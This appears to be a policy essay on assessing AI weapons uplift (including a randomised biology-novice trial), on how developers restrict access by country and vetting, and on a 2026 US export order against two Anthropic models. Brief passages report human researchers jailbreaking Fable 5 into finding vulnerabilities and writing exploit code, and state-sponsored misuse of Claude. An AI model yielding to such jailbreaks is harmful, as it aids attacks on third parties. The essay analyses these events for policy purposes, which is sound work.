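Red-teaming shows what people think a model could help them do. A randomised trial can directly estimate both probabilities in the uplift formula. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest one in this field, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together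 resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of 77 people with the models completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of 76 without them (6.6%). By the formula, the measured uplift was about minus 1.4 percentage points. A difference of one person is well within chance, so this doesn't mean the models made people less successful. The data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase.

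The trial was less informative than the researchers had hoped because the tasks were too hard. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. With so few successes, a trial of this size had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that the AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with the models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the main result doesn't establish one.

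Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices learn manual skills better from watching than from reading, and that they can't easily spot a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. Experts can do both, so if this explanation is right, the low uplift may be largely limited to novices. The models have also changed a lot since the trial, which ended almost ten months before Anthropic released Mythos 5. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

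Others think that safety assessments already give too much weight to hands-on skill. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that relying on it as a barrier can create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a lack of laboratory training isn't a reliable barrier, but it can't replace a trial because a single success doesn't reveal how many people tried and failed. A result from Hong and colleagues partly supports their argument, since more than half of the participants without AI grew human cells, a task that the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners.

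### What stands in for a state program

No comparable trial can enrol a state program. Governments with secret weapons programs won't volunteer them, and no ethics board would approve the experiment. There would also be far too few programs to divide into groups, and their work takes years. For the actors in CBRN-4, a developer therefore has to combine indirect evidence.

Expert ratings come closest to measuring weapons capability, because the experts consider whole weapons plans, but they judge those plans on paper. Anthropic couldn't check in a laboratory whether the biological designs from its tests of Mythos 5 would work. The rice exercise produced a result that outsiders could grade more openly, but applying it to weapons requires assuming that skill at protecting crops carries over. The automated tests are easy to repeat on every model and leave little room for opinion, but they cover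 narrow skills.

Developers can also look at how people use their models. The radio station WDBO reported in September on an Anthropic study of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. The study described unnamed actors who tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, and state-sponsored groups that spread propaganda. Such records are evidence of intent, which a laboratory test can't provide. They are poor evidence of how much the model could help a state, because Anthropic sees only the misuse it catches on its own service, and a state that stole the weights would leave no chat logs with the company.

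It isn't clear whether all this evidence overstates or understates uplift. Paper exercises probably exaggerate it, since a plan that impresses graders can still fail in the laboratory, as nearly all the novices did. But a state program would have laboratories to test the model's designs and years to correct them. One of Anthropic's results suggests that this matters. Mythos 5 improved on nearly every measure when it was given eight earlier attempts at the RNA task with their scores. A government can draw on that kind of feedback, unlike two people working for 16 hours.

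The indirect evidence is therefore reasonably good for comparing one model with the next, because the same weaknesses affect both. It is much worse for estimating how likely a given program is to succeed. This problem is manageable for CB-2, since a team of two recent PhDs and a language-model expert is fairly similar to the one the threshold describes. But nobody has tested anything like a national program with hundreds of staff.

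### Whose experts and whose intelligence

Political judgement can enter at the start, when somebody chooses the reference actor. *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025), a blog post, quotes a description of the danger as lifting a second-tier state program to the first tier. The description names no country, but a tester has to decide which programs belong in which tier before applying it. The budget and qualifications in CB-2 leave less to decide, though somebody still has to judge which teams are realistic threats.

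Developers need to know what real weapons programs look like to make that judgement, and most of the information is secret. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the 2026 threat assessment by US intelligence agencies, which concluded that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. This is a reasonable source for a company that can't gather such intelligence itself. But American agencies look mainly for threats to the United States, and other countries' intelligence services might list different states or describe the same programs as more or less advanced.

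Part of the assessment is unpublished. Experts with security clearance may know which technical problem has held a program back, and could test whether the model solves it. Governments generally give such clearance to their own citizens and sometimes to those of close allies. A test designed with American classified information could be very good at detecting help to the programs that the United States watches, but miss help to others. The result might still be true for every state with the same technical problem, but outsiders couldn't confirm this without seeing the test.

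Publishing the reference actor, the scoring rubric and the baseline would address part of the problem, and Anthropic has published much of this. For the secret part, testers from several countries could run the same protocol with their own information and compare findings. If American, British and Indian experts all found that the model removes a serious obstacle for a team of a given size, it would matter less that their countries have different enemies. Disagreement would at least show that the finding depended on who made it.

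Few organizations currently test these models. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's cyber abilities and its alignment, which is whether the model pursues the goals its developer intends. The card does not describe any government institute testing the model's chemical or biological abilities. The LessWrong review found no sign of independent assessment of those abilities for Mythos 5.1 before its release, and called this highly concerning because so much depended on opinion. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to require developers to use external evaluators. Such a rule would help, but a government that writes it will probably also have a say in which evaluators qualify.

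To check the finding properly, foreign testers would also need the model without its safeguards, the version that developers restrict most tightly. A government that can't get that version has to take the developer's word for what the model could do, even if the finding favours no state.

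## How do developers decide which governments and customers get access?

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their models in several ways. A customer must be in a permitted country and, at Anthropic, must not be owned by a company from an excluded country. For some services, customers must also prove who they are and what they want the model for. Only customers who pass further vetting get the most capable or least restricted models, and they must still follow rules on how they use them.

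### Countries and owners

The least precise way developers restrict access is by country. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* allow customers to use its services only in line with its Supported Regions Policy, which lists the places where it does business. RTÉ reported in September 2025 that companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were already excluded. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

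Anthropic's list of supported countries applies to its services as a whole, regardless of what a model can do, so a company in Iran can't use even the weakest model. Anthropic attributes all the exclusions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks" without giving separate reasons for each country. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a country is missing because of American sanctions, its own laws, or Anthropic's distrust of its government.

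In September 2025 Anthropic extended the exclusion to organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever they operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). That includes any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. Majority ownership is fairly easy to check from company records, but a firm could be barred without it. If a Chinese shareholder owned 45% of a firm, for example, Anthropic would have to judge for itself who controls the firm.

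Anthropic's main reason for blocking sales to Chinese firms was security. Authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, regardless of their employees' preferences. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that a company executive told the Financial Times the aim was to curb Beijing's military and intelligence use of the technology. The announcement also gave a political reason, a commitment to making transformative AI "advance democratic interests". Its commercial reason was that the excluded firms could compete with American and allied companies by using distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs.

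None of these reasons is a capability threshold result. A Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore loses access because of its ownership, and would not regain it even if Claude were found to be useless for weapons work. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, called the rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company.

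The announcement connects access with testing in one place, where Anthropic called for rigorous evaluation of capabilities relevant to national security, including those that "could be exploited by US adversaries". A tester who treated that phrase as instructions would be using the customer list to decide which capabilities to look for.

### Identity, purpose and policing

OpenAI checks some customers more closely before they can use its programming interface. Its *API Organization Verification* describes a review that can include business-registration or tax records, document checks, and compliance or risk screening. People who verify their identity need a physical government ID from a supported country or territory. Nationality can therefore matter even for someone living in a supported country, if their only ID comes from an unsupported one. OpenAI makes the decision itself, for reasons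 of legal compliance and security.

A customer's purpose is harder to verify than its identity, since the customer can lie about it. Anthropic relies on monitoring by its Safeguards Team, which looks for violations of the company's *Usage Policy* and can slow, suspend or end a customer's access. The policy bans weapons work by all users, including any design or production of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and names no country. By default, a defence laboratory in an allied state has no more right to help with weapons work than anyone else. Customers with legitimate work that the safeguards block can apply for adjusted safeguards through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program.

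Anthropic's rules for police once differed by country. In May 2024, *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced that law enforcement authorities in more countries could use its products for a limited set of tasks, such as call-centre support and summarising documents. The current policy doesn't list countries. It forbids all users from using the products to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or sentence, or for facial recognition or predictive policing, but it allows police and courts to do legal research and analysis. The stated concern is harm to the people affected, so these limits don't distinguish between governments as the country list did. Anthropic can still change them in contracts with "certain governmental customers".

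### Project Glasswing

The most detailed evidence about how developers choose between customers comes from cybersecurity, where both companies run large trusted-access programs. Anthropic created Project Glasswing in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. The company restricted access because it judged a model with these capabilities too dangerous to release.

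The first members of Project Glasswing included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Press reports at the time counted about 40 organisations, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives roughly 50 initial partners. On 2 June the company added about 150 more, in over 15 countries, after working with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government.

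Anthropic selected organisations by how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members work in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet security requirements before getting the model.

The country list had already ruled out some organisations before this criterion applied, so the criterion is less neutral between countries than it looks. For example, the maintainer of software that runs a Chinese power grid would be ineligible, even though that software could easily affect 100 million people. Capability explains why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but not which organisations with critical software were allowed to apply.

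Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new members. The fullest public list of countries comes from an unnamed Financial Times source, relayed by TechCrunch and then by Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. It names 14 countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. TechCrunch described them as friendly to the United States. None is an adversary, though Switzerland, which is neutral, and India, which has no defence treaty with Washington, aren't allies.

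The government of a country on this list didn't necessarily get the model. In July, a month after organisations in several EU countries had reportedly joined, the European Commission was still negotiating for access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that a Commission spokesperson looked forward to "intensifying" the talks and said the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. There is no public record of Anthropic formally refusing the EU. The US government may have contributed to the delay, because it had restricted Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from 12 to 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

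India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, got access to Mythos some time after June, according to The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. The agency then limited its use to small datasets because it didn't want to expose sensitive government data to a model on someone else's servers. So a government can pass a developer's vetting and still not trust the developer enough to use the model fully.

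American agencies have had the widest access. In April, parts of the intelligence community and the federal cybersecurity agency were already testing Mythos, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. The Indian Express also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use the model for offensive operations. If that is right, the US government could use Mythos in a way that Glasswing, a defensive program, doesn't offer its members.

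By December, Anthropic had made a successor, Mythos 5.2, available to verified US public-sector security teams on Amazon's cloud for American government work. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), that cloud was the first place where approved customers could use Mythos on material covered by American arms-export rules. Teams have to pass the Cyber Verification Program and meet further conditions. unwire.hk also reports that some pilot participants say they found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed.

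### Daybreak

OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has been broader from the start. Its main benefit is fewer refusals. eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive about authorised security work than the ordinary GPT-5.5, but not necessarily more powerful. The EU therefore got a different kind of access from OpenAI than it wanted from Anthropic.

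OpenAI has two access tiers. Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as code review and incident response, reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol. Daybreak Red, for advanced security testing, also reduces refusals on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity, and gives access to specialised models. The most capable of these, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval. Vetting therefore increases with the model's capability. A capability finding can determine how carefully OpenAI checks applicants without determining who passes.

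OpenAI considers an applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use, and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan and a physical security key, and must pass an identity check. If they fail verification, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. Governments have their own application route. Daybreak isn't available in every region.

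OpenAI says the program includes "thousands" of security professionals, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That can't be compared directly with Glasswing's figure of 200, which counts organisations. Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare were among the partners that joined in the August expansion covered by Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services in the United States and abroad.

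Several foreign governments have access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. When OpenAI announced the Ukrainian offer in September, it cited persistent Russian cyberattacks.

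OpenAI treats these governments somewhat differently from the American one. Under an agreement that began on 1 October 2026, it promised to approve every verified federal, state, local and tribal government body in the United States for Daybreak Blue, at half price. For ordinary customers, signing a contract doesn't guarantee approval. A foreign ministry therefore has to apply for approval that an American county is promised, even though the county may have much weaker security.

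OpenAI gives a political reason for some of these choices. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, said of the NATO arrangement that "the people defending our democracies" should have the most advanced technology, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*.

### Should developers favour democracies?

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw no strong reason to expect AI to advance democracy and peace by itself, since it can also improve propaganda and surveillance. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and limiting its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use this lead to achieve military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI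 with countries that supported it, so that its rivals would eventually do better by joining than by holding out.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argued that democracies should use AI for national defence, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He ruled out using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against democracies' own people. He also counted AI companies among the actors that could gain too much power.

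His argument is mainly about chips and military advantage, so using it to decide which customers get access requires further assumptions. One is that commercial access to a model helps a rival state, which seems likely for hacking and for companies that want to copy the model. Another is that the rival can't get similar help elsewhere. That is much less certain, because Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

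Favoring democracies also makes sense only if democracy is a good guide to which governments will use a model responsibly. Elected governments answer to courts and voters, which is an advantage. But they also run offensive hacking programs, and an election can change their intentions faster than a developer revises its policy. Developers don't strictly favor democracies either. OpenAI apparently lets some customers have their requests processed in the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that is a close partner of the United States. Alignment with Washington seems to explain developers' choices better than democracy does.

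Critics can object that a private company is then making foreign policy. A company that decides whose power grid gets checked for flaws first affects the security of countries whose citizens have no say over it. Glasswing's unpublished membership makes this worse, because a government still waiting can't see whom Anthropic preferred or why. Omran Sharaf, a UAE assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should be included in setting such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". He was talking mainly about American policy, but a foreign government has even less influence over a company's rules.

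Anthropic could reply that it can't avoid choosing. Selling to every government would also affect the balance of power between them, and a company that believes its model is dangerous has good reason to ask who will use it. Anthropic consulted the US government before expanding Glasswing. That answers the complaint that the company acted alone, but it won't reassure officials in Brussels or Abu Dhabi, because their access would then depend on American foreign policy instead of Anthropic's decisions.

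The objection is weaker when a developer applies a published criterion that outsiders can check, such as the number of people an attack would affect. A developer that says it aims to advance democratic interests is more open to the objection, because a company has no special authority to say which governments do that. Excluding countries from defensive uses does less harm than it seems to, because the results can also protect people in countries without access. Poland's cyber agency used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in software for MikroTik routers, and the manufacturer's fixes protect anyone who installs them.

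### How well do the exclusions hold?

Anthropic introduced its ownership rule because, it acknowledged, companies from restricted regions were still using its services despite the country list, for instance through subsidiaries elsewhere. Three later cases show that exclusions can fail in different ways.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic already excluded China, and a test of company ownership would have done little to stop a covert state operation. But the group was using Anthropic's own service, so the company could detect it, close the accounts and warn the victims.

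In February 2026 Anthropic reported copying on a much larger scale, accusing three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Copying is harder to reverse than espionage, because closing an account doesn't remove what a rival model has already learned. The copy may be weaker than the original, but Anthropic can't control its safeguards or who uses it.

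In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to vetted partners. The report didn't link them to any government, but if people without a state's resources could get in, Anthropic had to consider that an intelligence service might too.

These cases are only the failures that somebody noticed, and nobody outside the companies can compare them with the number of failed attempts to get around exclusions, so they don't show that exclusions are useless. Exclusion probably makes access slower, smaller in scale and easier to cut off. It can also burden people it isn't meant to stop. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers complain that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the guardrails removed.

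The failures matter for thresholds because the danger from an excluded state depends on two quantities:

added chance of a weapon = P(the state gets the model) × uplift if it does

Access rules can reduce the chance that an excluded program gets a model, while a capability threshold concerns how much the model would help the program if it did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would raise the program's chance of success by 20 percentage points, and that the program has a 10% chance of getting the model despite the rules. The model then adds two percentage points to the program's overall chance of success.

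Keeping the measurement independent of the customer list makes it easier for a developer to reassess the danger after a breach. If the developer discovers that the chance of access is really 30%, the danger triples to six points, and it can calculate this without testing the model again. If it had left the excluded program out of its tests, it would know about the breach but not how much the program had gained.

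## What happened when the United States decided access by nationality?

US export law describes items separately from deciding who may receive them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, has a control list that describes goods, software and technology by technical features, such as chip speed. Each entry has a reason for control, such as national security or missile technology, and a country chart shows which destinations require an export licence for that reason. Other rules require a licence because of the customer or the purpose, for instance when the buyer is a foreign military intelligence service. A fast chip therefore has the same list entry whether the buyer is in Canada or Iran, and only the licence requirement differs.

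The law also treats some transfers inside the United States as exports. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the regulations count this as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer on a work visa may therefore need a licence to see a design that a colleague can open without one.

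The Biden administration applied this structure to AI models in January 2025, in the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised its chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The new list entry, ECCN 4E091, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule required a licence to export these weights to any country, but exempted companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories.

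This computing threshold was actor-neutral, because the computing used to train a model is the same whoever wants the weights. But it did not measure what the model could do, so it was only a rough substitute for a capability threshold. It also applied only to the weights, not to people using a model over the internet.

The government never enforced the AI diffusion rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), though some later accounts treat it as rescinded in May 2025. So when the government decided to restrict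 two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, its regulations still contained a technical threshold for AI models that officials had been told not to enforce.

### The order of 12 June

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and security. It called for a voluntary process in which developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq (2026).

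Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. Fable 5, the version with strong safeguards, was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The regulations define a foreign person, roughly, as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. The order therefore applied equally to a Chinese ministry, a British bank, a Canadian programmer in Seattle and Anthropic's foreign staff.

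Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. He used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that it needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

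An unnamed official gave a fuller explanation in Axios' *Scoop*, saying that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos and that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which could happen within weeks. Kessler told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, was responsible for assessing models.

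The other company was Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The concern was therefore hacking, and neither the official nor Anthropic mentioned chemical or biological weapons.

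### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order didn't require a general shutdown. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic disabled them for all customers that night because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

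A company running an online service usually knows roughly where a user is and who pays the bill, but neither fact establishes citizenship or permanent residency. It can't distinguish a French student in Boston from an American student in the same room. Business accounts are harder, because Anthropic may know that a customer is a Delaware corporation without knowing which of its employees are foreign.

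Deemed-export rules are easier to follow in a laboratory or chip company, where the employer knows its staff and controls who can open a file. But Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people and, according to Mondaq, had 90 minutes to comply. If 100 million of those people were foreign nationals and a hastily built check wrongly let through one in a thousand, Anthropic would have given 100,000 people access without a licence, and could have been penalised for each violation.

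Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. That could make a similar order easier to follow, though users can lie about their nationality and many people have more than one. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned developers and their customers that they would need to consider their own controls for checking users' nationality.

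### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, while President Trump and Lutnick were travelling to the G7 summit in France. Access to American models became an issue at the summit. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shutdown as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports attempts at the summit to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced AI. It also reports that Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access within days.

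The government first eased the restrictions on 26 June, but not for allied governments. Lutnick removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex to a new letter, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick wrote that officials had evaluated the "diversion risks", the risk that the model would reach someone the government wanted to exclude, and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged and reserved the right to alter the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

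This second letter partly solved the problem of checking nationality by making access depend on membership of an approved organisation. A German engineer could use Mythos 5 without a licence only if their employer was on the list, so Anthropic could check employers instead of passports. Oddly, Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable after some customers had regained access to the less restricted Mythos 5.

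The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that it did so after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's published list includes giving officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quickly reporting serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and devoting staff and computing power to joint research. Anthropic also promised to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. None of these commitments concerns which countries may use its models.

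Accounts differ on what remained restricted for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, wrote that both models were again available to their respective users. According to Anthropic, the June order's licence requirement no longer applied to Mythos 5 either, but as of 30 June the company had restored the model only for a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government about other Glasswing partners, both US and foreign. Foreign partners therefore still had to wait for Anthropic and Washington to agree.

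| Date in 2026 | Licence rule | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | No special requirement | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Licence needed for all foreign persons, for both models | None | None |
| 26 June | Exemption for listed organisations, for Mythos 5 only | None | More than 100 US organisations, as Anthropic restored their access |
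| 30 June | Requirement lifted for both | The public, from 1 July | A set of US organisations, with others under discussion |

### Is a prompt an export?

Lutnick's first letter relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought there was a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services but knew of no precedent for using the second provision to restrict every foreigner in the world.

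A more basic question is whether anything leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or source code. BIS had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

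The government's best argument may be distillation, which Anthropic itself had accused Chinese developers of using to copy Claude. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, the government could argue that giving access amounts to releasing the technology. But the deemed export regulations already exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* uses this comparison to argue that the possibility of copying doesn't turn access into a release. The essay accepts that foreign employees who work directly with the weights are probably a different case.

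No court ruled on the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it cancelled. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by Spencer Fane, the company's law firm.

How far the government can use export law to control access to models depends on whether a prompt counts as an export. If it does, the government can exclude any foreign customer of any American developer without a new law. If it doesn't, export law mainly controls the transfer of weights, and developers keep most of the choice over who uses their services.

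### A safeguard failure and a nationality rule

The official reasons for the order don't fit its scope very well. A jailbreak that got round Fable 5's safeguards triggered the order. A capability threshold measures what a model can do with its safeguards off, and a jailbreak doesn't change that. It raises the residual risk from users of every nationality. An American criminal could have used the Amazon researchers' prompts as easily as a foreign one. If the jailbreak was dangerous, the obvious response was to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model from everyone until Anthropic had repaired them.

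Anthropic repaired the safeguards by training a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The improvement applied to all users, so it offers no particular reason for having divided them by nationality.

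The official's point about hardening American systems is a better reason for the rule. If foreign intelligence services are the most dangerous users of a model good at hacking, keeping them away from it for a few weeks gives defenders time to fix their software. But that argument supports barring particular governments more than barring Canadians and Japanese. A hostile service could also get around the rule by opening an account under an American identity. And the rule would deprive an honest foreign bank of a tool it was using to find its own vulnerabilities.

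The government may not have trusted allied companies to keep the model to themselves. According to Semafor, officials were concerned that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider. South Korea is an American ally, so an exemption for allied countries wouldn't have removed this concern. Vetting each organisation would have removed it, and the second letter's annex, which listed only American organisations, was a step towards that.

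In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the reported ability wasn't special to Fable 5 because other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. After further tests, it reported that GPT-5.5, its own Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit in the report.

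If these results are right, the order denied Chinese users an ability they could already get from a Chinese model. GPT-5.5 also remained on sale abroad, so the government treated two American developers differently even though their models could do the same thing. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a model over such a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

Anthropic's evidence has limits, though. The company ran the comparison itself and had a commercial interest in getting its models back on the market. Weaker models can reproduce what Amazon found, but a more persistent attacker might still get something worse from Fable 5. The comparison is also irrelevant to Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The government could have made a reasonable case for restricting Mythos 5 on capability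 alone.

The US government made no public case that Mythos 5 was above a capability threshold and GPT-5.5 below it. It published no level of hacking ability above which a model would need a licence, so outsiders couldn't check. Kessler's testimony suggests that CAISI had made some assessment. The government may therefore have had a sound finding about capability, which would have been the same for every state, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the decision rested on that or on a political judgement about Anthropic or foreigners.

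Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could restore the usual structure of export law by publishing the technical features that worry it, once it has identified them, in a category of the control list reserved for newly controlled items. All developers would then know which models the government considered dangerous, and BIS could decide separately which countries needed a licence. The entry would be hard to write because the relevant abilities are changing quickly, and a detailed description might help attackers. A fairly general description would still have been more useful than none.

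Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Fortune (2026) noted that some found the complaint ironic because Amodei had called for an agency to license frontier models. The positions are consistent, since a company can want a regulator and still object to a private letter that gives no reasons.

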